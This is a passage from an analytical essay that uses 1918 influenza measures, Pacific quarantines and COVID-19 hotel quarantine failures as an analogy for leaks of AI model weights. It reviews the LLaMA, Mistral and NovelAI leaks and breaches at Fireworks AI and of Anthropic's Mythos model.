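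A city can exceed the ceiling by eliminating the infection and then keeping it out. Health authorities did this with SARS in 2003. In *Mitigation Strategies for Pandemic Influenza A*, Hollingsworth, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2011) attribute the success to features of the virus. People passed SARS on mainly after they fell ill, and it took longer to spread from one person to the next than influenza does. Several countries cut SARS transmission by more than 70%. Influenza patients infect many others before they have clear symptoms, so isolating the sick comes too late to stop much of the spread. Elimination was hardly realistic for American cities in 1918, with troops and trains moving between them.

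### San Francisco after May 1919

A stronger measure is not necessarily better if it has to end. Kollepara and colleagues derive the strength that brings a population exactly to the herd immunity threshold, if the measure starts early and stays in force until the infection has nearly disappeared:

best cut in transmission = 1 − ln(R0) / (R0 − 1)

For an R0 of 2, this is 31%. The table below applies the final-size relation to weaker and stronger cuts. The last column assumes that the city then lifts all its measures, a few infectious people remain or arrive, and there is no vaccine.

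| Cut in transmission (R0 = 2) | Infected while the measures last | Infected in total, after lifting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 64% | 64% |
| 31% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 31% | 65% |
| 50% | Almost nobody | 80% |

The figures in the middle column improve with each row, so the strictest city does best by that standard, but in the last column it does no better than a city that took no measures. The city in the 50% row keeps R at 1 while its measures last, so a handful of cases never becomes an epidemic. But almost nobody gains immunity, so the epidemic that follows when the measures end is as large as the one the city avoided.

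The estimate of a 90% saving belongs in the middle column. In this simple model, San Francisco would have needed to cut transmission by about 48% to achieve it, which is near the top of the range that Bootsma and Ferguson estimated for the best cities. A cut of 40% would have saved only about 60% of the infections. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on residents putting up with strict rules for eight months, in a city where thousands came to a meeting against masks in January. (Bootsma and Ferguson's own model has more moving parts, so these percentages are only a guide to how sensitive the result is.)

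Suppose the city had achieved its saving of more than 90% and then lifted all its measures at the end of May 1919. With a saving of 90%, about 8% of residents would have been immune, compared with the 50% needed, and R would have returned to 2 × 0.92, or 1.84. As a busy port, San Francisco could not have kept the virus out for long. Once an outbreak took hold, the final-size relation gives a total of about 77% infected, against 80% with no measures, so the saving would have shrunk to about 4%.

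Summer might have held the virus back for a few months, but the first influenza vaccines for general use did not arrive until the 1940s. Unless the virus had changed or people had stayed cautious, eight months of control would mostly have delayed the epidemic. The model therefore does not support reading the 90% figure to mean that San Francisco could have permanently prevented nearly all its deaths by keeping controls in place until May.

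Short measures, by contrast, fail because the epidemic outlasts them. If the infectious period is 2.6 days, as Hollingsworth and colleagues assume, a rough calculation suggests that an epidemic slowed by 31% would last about three months. Few cities in 1918 kept their measures for more than six weeks. Even a city that happened to choose the ideal strength would usually have reopened while infections were still common and suffered part of the overshoot it was trying to avoid.

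### The best time for a measure that cannot last

Di Lauro and colleagues show that when officials know they can close a city only once, for a few weeks, the best time to do it depends on what they want to achieve.

A temporary lockdown at the first sign of disease does almost nothing to reduce the total number of infections. Suppose R0 is 2 and a city imposes an unusually effective lockdown that stops all transmission until the virus has almost vanished. If the lockdown starts when 1% of people have caught the disease, the virus returns after it ends, and 79% eventually catch it. The total is 76% if the lockdown starts at 10%, 66% if it starts at 30%, and 50% if it starts at 50%, when the epidemic is at its natural peak. An early lockdown prevents few infections directly because few people are infectious, and it leaves nearly everyone susceptible to the next outbreak.

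In Di Lauro and colleagues' own simulation, R0 is 2.5 and the measure blocks four of every five transmissions for twice as long as a typical infection lasts. Total infections are lowest if the measure begins when about 60% of people have been infected, again close to the peak. They see the same pattern in the 2009 influenza pandemic. Many schools outside Mexico shut after their first case, and almost all the pupils were still susceptible when they reopened, so the closures gave people time to prepare but probably did little to change the size of the outbreak. In Britain, the summer holidays came later in the epidemic, split it into two smaller peaks and significantly reduced total infections.

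To lower the peak, which matters most to hospitals, the measure should start sooner, so that some infections happen before it and some after. To delay infections as much as possible, it should start immediately, so no single start date achieves all these aims.

This seems to conflict with the 23 cities, where earlier action went with fewer deaths. Part of the explanation is that cities that acted "early" in 1918 had often still acted late, only less late than others. Deaths lagged about ten days behind infections, so infections could have grown another tenfold by the time a rise in deaths alarmed officials. By Di Lauro and colleagues' rule, a measure should start slightly less than its planned duration before the expected peak, so a four-week closure should begin almost four weeks before it. At that point a city has seen few deaths and the danger is still hard to believe. Few cities acted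 early enough to risk starting too soon.

*Optimal intervention strategies for minimizing total incidence during an epidemic* (2022) reviews other theoretical work on the same problem, with different limits on a society's resources. If the only aim is to minimise infections within those limits, all the studies it describes favour waiting, suppressing the infection with a single block of constant restrictions, and then relaxing. None of them recommends opening and closing several times, as Denver did.

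Nobody can reliably start a measure on the ideal date. In *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020) calculated the effect of bad timing for a disease like COVID-19, with an R0 of 3 and an infectious period of 14 days. Without measures, about 30% of the population would be infectious at the peak. A well-timed measure lasting 28 days brings this below 15%. If the same measure starts a week late, the peak is hardly lower than with no measure. Starting a week early is less harmful, because the second peak is slower and smaller than the peak after a late start, and officials still have time to adjust their response.

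Delay did more harm in the 1918 influenza epidemic. In Morris and colleagues' example, infections grow nearly threefold with each week of delay early in the epidemic. At a doubling time of three days, they grow fivefold. Morris and colleagues conclude that measures should be strong, early and, if possible, sustained, which is sound advice for officials who cannot know where they are on the epidemic curve. They also recommend weak, long-lasting measures, because these flatten the curve and reduce the harm from mistiming a stricter measure.

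Their proof implies that the best temporary measure for lowering the peak always leaves two peaks of equal height, one while it is in force and one afterwards. A city with no second peak had therefore acted too late to get the lowest possible peak. Philadelphia had a single very high peak, and St Louis had two modest ones. A second peak shows only that enough susceptible people remained for the infection to grow again. It is poor evidence that a city should have taken no measures, or even that it reopened on the wrong day.

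Hollingsworth and colleagues considered measures that must last until a vaccine arrives, six months after the first case. They simulated a country of 58 million people, starting from one infected person, with an R0 of 1.8. So few people caught the disease in the first five weeks that starting measures before then gained almost nothing. The best plan was to start several weeks into the epidemic when officials had several goals to meet before the vaccine arrived, including a limit on the number of cases. Hollingsworth and colleagues also compared Bootsma and Ferguson's estimates for the American cities, where measures cut transmission by 0% to 60% and lasted from one week to three months. Cities with stronger measures did not systematically lift them sooner or later than the others.

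All these results assume that people who recover stay immune. If immunity fades, passing the herd immunity threshold once does not protect a population permanently. *Optimizing infectious disease mitigation under dynamic conditions* (Müller, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studies this case by adding up the costs of infections and restrictions over several years. It assumes that stricter restrictions cost more, so that cutting transmission by two thirds costs twice as much as cutting it by half.

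The best policy tightens abruptly, rather than gradually, as the disease gets more severe. With an R0 of 2, the best policy for a mild disease is to do nothing, but above a critical level of severity it is to halve transmission for as long as the disease is around. Moderate restrictions are best only in special cases, such as when infections become much more harmful once hospitals fill up. If the disease is severe, even a short delay in starting does a lot of harm.

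The severity in this model includes a judgement about how many restrictions a life is worth, so two governments with the same data could fall on opposite sides of the jump. A policy that halves transmission indefinitely is also no use to a city that will abandon it after six weeks. Di Lauro and colleagues suggest that officials ask themselves whether they would keep a measure in place if infections stayed at their current level or rose, and lifting it would increase them further. If the answer is no, the measure is temporary and they should plan for what happens afterwards. Officials in Denver and San Francisco would probably have had to answer no in 1918, since both gave way to public opposition within weeks.

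### What the delay was worth

Lipsitch called slowing transmission "just delay" unless it allows time for a vaccine. Suppose San Francisco had had a fully effective vaccine in May 1919, when 8% of its residents were immune. Vaccinating another 42% of the population, all of whom had not yet had the disease, would have reached the herd immunity threshold, and the city could have reopened and kept nearly all of its 90% reduction in deaths. Without a vaccine, the same eight months of closure would have prevented almost no deaths in the end.

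Lipsitch's statement is a little too strong. Doctors may learn to treat a disease better, and health departments may become able to trace contacts, which Di Lauro and colleagues count among the reasons to delay infections. Australia's experience is also hard to reconcile with the view that delay achieves nothing without a vaccine. No vaccine followed its quarantine, yet its eventual death rate was far below the average for other countries. The virus may have weakened in the meantime, although in Sydney it killed a larger share of patients in the second wave than in the first. People may also have chosen to keep their distance often enough to reduce the overshoot.

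So premise 2 holds up, with a qualification. Susceptible people were the reason that a small amount of infection could restart the epidemic, and private caution or its absence affected when that happened. But they would have been just as susceptible after a closure of three months, or of eight, if the closure had kept them from catching the disease. The loss came from ending control before anything had replaced it, whether immunity, a vaccine or some other protection. A longer closure would have helped a great deal only if one of these had been on its way. (For AI, the corresponding question is what defenders could do with the time before others can match a leaked model, which "How much harm an early leak adds" considers.)

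## A pause in control and a breach of quarantine

When Denver and San Francisco reopened, influenza was still spreading in both cities. A leak of model weights is different because no unauthorised copy exists beforehand. The argument about short lapses treats the two situations alike. Here, a pause means lifting a measure for a time while the infection is already present, and a breach means the infection entering a place that was free of it. The harm from a pause depends heavily on how long it lasts. A breach occasionally starts an epidemic but often does not, and the outcome depends a lot on luck.

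### What a week without measures costs

With R for βS/γ and D for the average infectious period, 1/γ, the SIR equation for infectious people becomes

dI/dt = (R − 1) × I / D

While R stays roughly constant, infections therefore grow or shrink exponentially, and after a time t they have changed by a factor of

exp((R − 1)t / D)

Suppose a city's measures hold R at 0.8 and the infectious period is 3 days. The city drops its measures for one week, and R rises to 2. Infections grow by a factor of exp(7/3), or about tenfold. When the measures return, infections fall at only a fifth of the speed at which they rose, so the city needs 35 days to get back to where it was. In general,

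recovery time = length of pause × (R during the pause − 1) / (1 − R under control)

The infectious period drops out. A slower disease grows less during the week, but it also takes longer to decline.

These numbers are a little too high for 1918. They imply that infections double about every two days, whereas Mills and colleagues estimated three. The simple model treats people as infectious from the moment they catch the disease. If we add a latent period equal in length to the infectious period, and infections double every three days, then infections grow fivefold during a week's pause, and that growth takes about four weeks to undo.

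The table below uses the simple model again, starting with 100 infectious people. With R at 0.8 and no pause, they cause 80 further infections, then 64, then 51 and so on, for a total of 400. The last column gives the share of infections that would not have happened without the pause.

| Length of pause | Growth during the pause | Time to undo it | Further infections in total | Share due to the pause |
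|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 400 | – |
| 1 day | 1.4-fold | 5 days | 640 | 37% |
| 3 days | 2.7-fold | 15 days | 1,430 | 72% |
| 7 days | 10-fold | 35 days | 6,000 | 93% |
| 14 days | 106-fold | 70 days | 64,000 | 99% |

(The last row assumes a city so large that 64,000 infections hardly reduce the number of susceptible people.)

So a one-week pause can largely determine the outcome, provided that the measures would otherwise have lasted until the outbreak ended. The effect depends heavily on the length of the pause, since a one-day pause adds 240 infections and a two-week pause adds more than 60,000.

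The length of a pause depends partly on how soon anyone notices the damage. Beregi and Parag, in *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time*, simulated a disease like COVID-19 with officials who could change restrictions only at fixed reviews. Infections swung more widely and peaked higher when reviews came every 14 days instead of every 7, even with perfect data. Late reporting of cases had a similar effect. Officials in 1918 who waited for deaths to rise before closing again could hardly have ended a pause in less than the ten days between infection and death.

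### When restoring the measures is not enough

A city can reverse the rise in infections from a pause only if R falls below 1 after it restores its measures. The most effective measures in Bootsma and Ferguson's study cut transmission by 30-50%, which from an R0 of 2 leaves R between 1.0 and 1.4. At 1.0 infections stay at the higher level reached during the pause, and at 1.4 they keep growing. To get R down to 0.8, a city with a 50% cut also needed about 20% of its people to be immune, and a city with a 30% cut needed about 43%. Without that much immunity, people had to reduce contact more than the orders required.

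If the measures leave R at 1.4, a pause mainly changes the timing of the epidemic and adds little to total infections. One week at an R of 2 produces as much growth as two and a half weeks at 1.4, so the pause puts the city about ten days further into an epidemic it would have had anyway. The same one-week pause can therefore account for 93% of the later infections in one city and very few in another, depending on whether control was working beforehand.

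### Whether one introduction takes hold

Suppose that one infectious person arrives in a place where nobody has the disease and everyone can catch it. That person may recover without infecting anybody, or may infect one person who infects nobody else. Averages are of little use with so few cases, so epidemiologists model the chain of infections case by case, using a branching process.

Let q be the probability that a chain starting from one case dies out. In the simplest version, a case infects others at a constant rate β until recovery, which happens at a constant rate γ. The next event is an infection with probability R0/(1 + R0), or a recovery with probability 1/(1 + R0). A recovery ends the chain. An infection leaves two cases, and both of their chains have to die out, which has probability q². So

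q = 1/(1 + R0) + R0/(1 + R0) × q²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 1/R0. When R0 is above 1, the correct one is 1/R0, and the probability that the infection takes hold is

1 − 1/R0

If R0 is 2, a single introduction has a 50% chance of taking hold (1 − 1/R0). The same formula gives the herd immunity threshold, as a share of the population. With n separate introductions, the chance that at least one takes hold is 1 − (1/R0)^n, which is about 97% for five introductions when R0 is 2. If control measures are already in force, R0 is replaced by R, the reproduction number under those measures. When R is 1 or less, every chain of infection eventually dies out.

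An infection is less likely to take hold if a few people cause most of the transmission. According to *Population genetic models for the spatial spread of adaptive variants*, analyses of the early COVID-19 pandemic suggested that as few as 2-10% of infected people might account for up to 80% of transmission. As an extreme example, suppose that nine cases in ten infect nobody and the tenth infects 20 people. The average is still 2 infections per case, but a single arrival has a 90% chance of infecting nobody, and the chance that the infection takes hold drops from 50% to about 8%.

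The expected number of infections in the early generations is the same in both examples, because each case still infects two people on average. When spread is uneven, most introductions die out and the few that survive start with a burst of cases, so the same expected harm is concentrated in fewer outbreaks.

A longer breach matters because it lets in more infected people, each of whom might start an epidemic. Once one of them has, closing the border again prevents very little.

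### Islands and towns that shut themselves off

A single ship brought influenza to Western Samoa in 1918. The country lost 19–22% of its population, the highest death rate recorded for any country or territory in the pandemic (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008, *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*). From 23 November 1918, neighbouring American Samoa quarantined everyone arriving by sea for five days. Influenza did not arrive there until 1920, when it caused no recorded deaths in a population of about 8,000.

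McLeod and colleagues looked for similar cases across the South Pacific. They counted a quarantine as strict if officials monitored all passengers and crew for at least a day before letting them land.

| Place | Strict quarantine? | Influenza arrived | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Yes | 1920 | 0 |
| Tasmania | Yes | August 1919 | 0.8 |
| Mainland Australia | Yes | January 1919 | 2.4 |
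| New Caledonia | Yes | July 1921 | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | No | October 1918 | 7.4 |
| Fiji | No | 1918 | 52 |
| Tahiti | No | 1918 | 190 |
| Western Samoa | No | 1918 | 220 |

Fiji and Tahiti had quarantines, but they routinely released passengers who had no symptoms, and infected people can pass on influenza before they feel ill.

The damage from a breach of quarantine depends on the condition of the place as well as on the breach itself. The stark contrast between the two Samoas is often cited as proof of what one lapse can do, but New Zealand also had no strict quarantine, and its death rate was about a thirtieth of Western Samoa's. Food shortages and a lack of medical help made the epidemic in Western Samoa worse. Earlier exposure to influenza, poverty and crowding may also have differed between the islands, though McLeod and colleagues lacked the records to test this.

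Influenza eventually reached all four places with strict quarantine, after their quarantines ended or failed. All four still had low death rates, so mainland Australia was not the only place to do well after a delay. Tasmania's chief health officer thought the virus had become milder, but there is little good evidence for this.

*Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* describes Australia's quarantine, which began in October 1918. If a ship had had influenza on board, officials held it for a period that depended on the date of the latest case. They held ships from New Zealand and South Africa for seven days even if everyone seemed well. They took the temperature of each person in quarantine at least once a day and sent anyone above 37.2°C to hospital for observation. Long voyages helped because an outbreak on board had often ended before the ship reached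 port.

The sources disagree about when the virus got through quarantine. *Back to the Future*, a review of lessons from 1918, puts the breach in December 1918, and McLeod and colleagues put it in early January 1919. By late January there were outbreaks in Melbourne and Sydney, and according to *Is COVID-19 as Lethal as the Spanish Flu?* nobody has fully explained how they began. But Tasmania imposed its own quarantine on 27 January and stayed free of influenza for another six months. New Caledonia, which relied on Australia's seven-day quarantine of departing ships, stayed free of it until 1921.

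Some American communities tried the same thing on land. Markel, Stern and colleagues (2006), in *Nonpharmaceutical Influenza Mitigation Strategies, US Communities, 1918–1920 Pandemic*, call this "protective sequestration", keeping a healthy population apart from everyone else before the infection arrives. Gunnison, a mining town of 1,329 people in Colorado, cut itself off from 31 October 1918 to 20 January 1919. It had no cases, while the rest of the county had two, one of them fatal. The naval base on Yerba Buena Island, in San Francisco Bay, closed itself off for two months. None of its roughly 6,000 residents caught influenza in that time, despite the epidemic in the city.

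We can learn little from these successes about how often such a policy works, because Markel and colleagues chose communities that had at most one death. They could not prove that the measures had protected any of them, and thought the evidence was strongest for Yerba Buena and possibly Gunnison. Fletcher, a Vermont village of 737 people, seems to have escaped through remoteness and luck. This is plausible because, in the branching process with an R0 of 2, half of all single introductions die out on their own.

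Containment in Alaska sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* (Khakurel, Sattenspiel and Mamelund, 2025) identifies eight communities there that kept influenza out during the first wave, including Fairbanks, with about 3,500 people. These communities restricted travel or quarantined travellers, with armed guards on the trails. Rough country and a lack of snow also limited travel that autumn.

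Cape Nome quarantined the passengers of the season's last steamship, which arrived on 20 October. The health officer saw no symptoms and ended the quarantine after three days. Deaths began in early November and reached 334, or 8.5% of the population. Douglas, a town of about 1,700, also had deaths after ending a successful quarantine, but it restored its measures within about ten days and only six people died. Khakurel and colleagues suggest that residents may have been more careful by then, though the records are too sparse to be sure.

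### COVID-19 quarantine failures in Australia and New Zealand

The 1918 cases come mostly from people looking for striking successes or disasters. To learn what a typical breach does, researchers have to count all breaches, including those that had no consequences. Australia and New Zealand offered a chance to do this during the COVID-19 pandemic, because both repeatedly eliminated the virus at home while holding returning travellers in hotels for 14 days.

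Grout, Katar and colleagues (2021), in *Failures of quarantine systems for preventing COVID‐19 outbreaks*, counted a failure whenever the virus passed from the quarantine system to a border worker, a health worker or someone in the community. They found 32 failures, 22 in Australia and 10 in New Zealand, up to 15 June 2021. About 645,000 travellers had passed through quarantine and 5,206 of them had tested positive, so there was one failure for every 163 infected travellers.

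*Estimating the Failure Risk of Quarantine Systems for Preventing COVID-19 Outbreaks* (Grout, Katar and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, describes 31 failures individually. They are sorted by size below.

| Known infections by June 2021 | Number of failures | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | None reported |
| 2 to 6 | 10 | None reported |
| 13 to 63 | 6 | None reported |
| More than 100, outside Victoria's second wave | 2 | 3 |
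| Victoria's second wave, over 19,800 in all | 2 | More than 800 |

About two thirds of the failures led to six or fewer infections. Ten of the 31 failures caused or contributed to an outbreak of more than ten known cases. Victoria's second wave, centred on Melbourne in 2020, accounts for more than 99% of the deaths.

Genetic tests traced about 90% of that wave's cases to a family of four who had returned in mid-May and stayed at the Rydges Hotel, where workers caught the virus. Almost 10% came from a second hotel, the Stamford Plaza. If deaths were split the same way as cases, the Rydges breach caused about 90% of all deaths from quarantine failures in both countries. Victoria needed a 112-day lockdown to end the wave.

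The breach came at an unlucky time and would probably have died out if it had happened a month or so earlier. According to *A modelling approach to estimate the transmissibility of SARS-CoV-2*, the estimated potential for transmission in Australia was below 1 in April 2020, when people were still keeping their distance. By early June it was above 1 in most states and territories, as restrictions eased and people grew less careful.

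How many failures look harmless depends on how hard people search for them. *COVID-19 in low-tolerance border quarantine systems* (Zachreson, Shearer and colleagues, 2022) reports 14 detected breaches in Australia between April 2020 and March 2021, nine of which led to onward transmission. This proportion is probably too high, because a breach that infects nobody else may go undetected. Grout and colleagues cite genetic evidence from New Zealand that only 19% of introductions led to more than one further case. The simple branching formula predicts that 67% take hold at an R0 of 3, the value that Zachreson and colleagues use for the early virus. Uneven spread and the restrictions in force could both explain the gap. *Vaccination and testing of the border workforce for COVID-19* lists 14 breaches in New Zealand by March 2021, more than Grout and colleagues found there by June. Missed failures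 are likely to be small, so a fuller count would make the typical failure look even less harmful.

Some of the failures stayed small because of the response to them. Nine lockdowns followed quarantine failures, including a five-day lockdown of most of Western Australia's population after one security guard tested positive. Sydney contained a cluster of 217 cases in 32 days by locking down only the affected suburbs, according to *Simulating Transmission Scenarios of the Delta Variant of SARS-CoV-2 in Australia*. Deaths therefore understate the harm from ordinary failures, since the response was often expensive.

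The figure of 99% applies only up to 15 June 2021, when the study ended. The last Australian failure on the list was a Sydney driver who carried international flight crews and tested positive that day. He counts as one case in the table above. The more infectious Delta variant then spread through Sydney, which had more than 100 cases within ten days. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that daily cases later peaked at 1,495 in New South Wales and 1,955 in Victoria. The peak in Melbourne's 2020 wave was about 700. The Sydney outbreak supports the same conclusion, because one more failure out of about thirty led to an epidemic far larger than nearly all the others combined.

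A few breaches caused almost all the deaths. The harm from a typical breach is therefore a poor estimate of the average, and a short run of harmless breaches is weak evidence of safety. If each breach has a one in ten chance of starting an outbreak, there is a 35% chance that the first ten start none. Grout and colleagues warn against using their average number of deaths per failure to predict future deaths, because a single outbreak determined that average.

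### Why a weight leak is more like a breach

No study compares weight leaks with quarantine failures, so this comparison is inference. During a pause in control, the infection is already in many people, and restoring the measures lowers transmission from all of them. A developer's security protects only the original file. If it fails for an hour, repairing it may prevent another theft but does nothing to copies already stolen. The recovery formula therefore has no counterpart for a leak unless somebody can act on those copies.

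An access breach is more like a pause, because its length matters and the host can end it. But it does not grow exponentially as an epidemic does, and it becomes a weight leak if the intruder copies the file.

For a weight leak, the number of people who obtain a copy probably matters more than how long the leak lasts. A thief who spends a month inside a company's network may leave with one copy, while a file posted publicly by mistake could reach hundreds of people in an hour. The argument is right that a short leak can be as bad as a long one. That doesn't mean every leak spreads equally far, just as not every infected traveller in a Melbourne hotel started an epidemic.

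If leaks behave like breaches of quarantine, most will add little harm and a few will add a great deal, and it may be hard to tell at first which are which. In that case, the experience of Denver and San Francisco is a poor guide to leaks, and the record of quarantine failures is a better one. The section "How copied weights spread, and where infection is a poor model" discusses whether copies spread as unevenly as infections.

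The comparison can understate the danger of a leak that has not spread. An infected traveller who infects nobody recovers within days or weeks and is no longer a threat, but a stolen file remains usable. Its holder can use the model without sharing it, or pass it on a year later. The comparison also depends on the place being free of infection to begin with. If anyone can already download an equally capable open-weight model, the leak is more like one extra case arriving in a city that already has an epidemic.

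## What past leaks and breaches of AI models show

There are too few known leaks of model weights to test properly whether their harm is as uneven as that of quarantine breaches. Three well-known leaks put a company's weights on the public internet. In several other incidents, outsiders used a model or a model attacked outsiders, but the weights apparently did not leak. The three leaks support premise 3, that nobody can recall copies once people pass them on, but they do not test premise 4, that a short leak spreads as far as a long one, because nobody closed any of them quickly.

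### The search for a confirmed theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025. The closest case since then was an October 2026 breach at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October the company discovered that an intruder was using its internal credentials. In its first public notice, it reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*. On 24 October intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider. On 9 November Fireworks announced that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the incomplete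 models as unfinished model weights.

The Fireworks breach still falls well short of the theft of a frontier model. The weights belonged to customers, and intruders who could open the files did not necessarily copy them. At least one customer, Notion, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, so some of the unfinished models may have been adaptations of files that anyone can download. But the delay in reporting matters for judging the rest of the record. Fireworks knew on 6 October that it had an intruder and brought in outside investigators, but it took about a month to report that anyone had accessed model weights.

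News reports also use the word "theft" for events in which nobody obtains the model's weights. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) covers Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms used large networks of accounts to extract the capabilities of its Claude models. A firm can collect a model's answers this way and train its own model to imitate them, but it doesn't get the original weights. Anthropic also published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging error. Anyone who copied the code got the software around the model but not the model itself.

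### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, it beat GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on all 20 tasks in one comparison. Researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could ask for the weights if they agreed not to use them commercially. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved these requests case by case.

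A week later, on Friday 3 March, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the whole package through BitTorrent. People who download a file with BitTorrent also send pieces of it to each other, so the file can remain available after the first uploader stops sharing it. The leaker was most likely someone Meta had approved, according to Futurism.

People began using the first copies almost immediately. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reported that a user posted on 4 March that he had finished the download and was running the smallest model. It used about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single expensive gaming card could provide. Other users put the files on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where programmers share their work, and Meta sent takedown requests. One user proposed adding the download link to Meta's own page on GitHub. The takedown requests may have made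 the files harder to find on those two sites, but several torrents were already circulating, and no single company could remove them.

In the following weeks LLaMA became much easier to use. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, free software that could run the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop. It stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrank the smallest model from about 14 gigabytes to about 4. Three days later a group at Stanford University announced Alpaca, which they had made by training the smallest model further to follow instructions. This cost them less than $600.

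The leak did not cause all of this. Alpaca would probably have existed without it, because Meta was already giving the weights to researchers like those at Stanford. But software for running LLaMA at home would have had few users if only approved researchers had held the weights. The number of people who can use a leaked model may also keep growing after the leak. Someone who downloaded LLaMA on 3 March and found it too big for their computer could run it a week later.

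The effect of the leak depends on what Meta would have done without it. On 18 July 2023, 137 days after the torrent appeared, Meta published the weights of Llama 2, a better model, and allowed most businesses to use it. If Meta would have done this on the same date without the leak, then the leak gave the public a model of this kind about four and a half months early. The only harm attributable to the leak would then be harm done in those months, and later harm made possible by the tools people built or the experience they gained in the extra time.

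The leak may have influenced Meta's decision to publish Llama 2. By July the company had watched outsiders improve its first model for free, and it could no longer restrict that model to selected users. If the leak persuaded Meta to publish Llama 2, then the leak's effects include the good and bad effects of Llama 2, which are far larger than those of the leak alone. People outside the company have no good way to tell whether it did. The influenza comparison does not have this difficulty, since a breach of quarantine does not persuade health officers to abolish the quarantine.

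The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) quoted the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Nobody appears to have traced a particular fraud or attack to the leaked files. That is weak evidence that there were none, because a phishing email written with LLaMA looks like any other, and its sender has no reason to say how they wrote it.

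### Mistral and NovelAI

The next well-known leak came from a customer. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded the model miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, the upload's notes described the same prompt format that Mistral, a French AI company, used for its models. An anonymous user posted a link to the files on 4chan the same day, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

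Within a few days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's and wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had built it from Llama 2 and finished the main training by September 2023, so it was about four months old. Mistral had rounded the leaked copy's weights to make the file smaller (quantisation). The copy also carried a watermark, which can help a company work out which customer a copy came from but can't help it get the copy back.

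Mistral does not seem to have tried to get the leaked model back. Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* (2024) reports that Mensch left a comment on the upload page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". The files were still there when VentureBeat published its article. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the upload page, one user argued that it was too late to recall the model. He was probably right, because a link had been on 4chan since the first day, but nobody tested the claim.

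Mensch had reason to be relaxed about the leak, because anyone could already legally download a model of roughly the same quality. In early tests by users, the leaked model performed about as well as Mixtral, a strong model that Mistral had previously published, or slightly better. The leak mainly hurt Mistral, which had been supplying the model to selected customers.

NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and pictures, had an earlier leak in October 2022, which is less well documented. The company said that somebody had broken into its code repositories, which would make this a theft rather than a leak by an approved recipient. That would seem to conflict with the finding of no confirmed theft, unless the company's statement has too little detail to confirm that outsiders took the weights themselves.

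Anlatan, the company that owns NovelAI, said in a takedown notice to GitHub that it had caught the same user distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. A post on Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, reproduces what appears to be a complaint dated 12 November 2022 from Anlatan to Google about leaked model files. Other users dismissed the poster as a spammer, so the post is weak evidence. If the complaint is genuine, Anlatan was still trying to get copies removed a month after the break-in.

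| Leak | How long the files were public | Known spread | Attempts at removal | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Probably a month or more | One user distributed them at least twice | Takedown notices, with copies reappearing | Loss of control over a paid product |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Indefinitely, through torrents | In use within a day, on laptops within about a week | Takedown requests, which did not stop the torrents | No fraud or attack traced to it |
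| Mistral, January 2024 | At least several days, with no known end | On Hugging Face and 4chan the same day | None known | No fraud or attack traced to it |

In all three cases, someone who had the files wanted strangers to have them too. That person needed to act only once, and after that the length of the original lapse made no difference. This fits the argument that short leaks can be as bad as long ones. But these cases don't show what happens when a company exposes a file by mistake for an hour and then notices. With LLaMA, a day was already too long. The files may have spread less in the first hour, but nobody seems to have counted the downloads.

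LLaMA and the Mistral model also both probably leaked through people the developer had trusted with a copy. If so, better security on the developer's own servers would not have prevented either leak. The risk of this kind of leak grows with the number of recipients. If 1,000 people hold a file and each has a one in a thousand chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The same arithmetic applies to repeated introductions of a virus, except that one careless recipient is enough to put the file on a public site.

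### Incidents in which the weights apparently stayed put

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had used it to find and fix 271 flaws. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave access to about 40 companies so they could repair their systems first.

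A handful of people in a private chat group were using Anthropic's Mythos model on the day it was announced. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group had used the model continuously since then and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems. The group had apparently not used the model for cyberattacks.

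There is no sign that anybody took the weights, so this was an access breach, which Anthropic or its vendor could end. The users could still keep any output they had already received from the model, including details of any security flaws.

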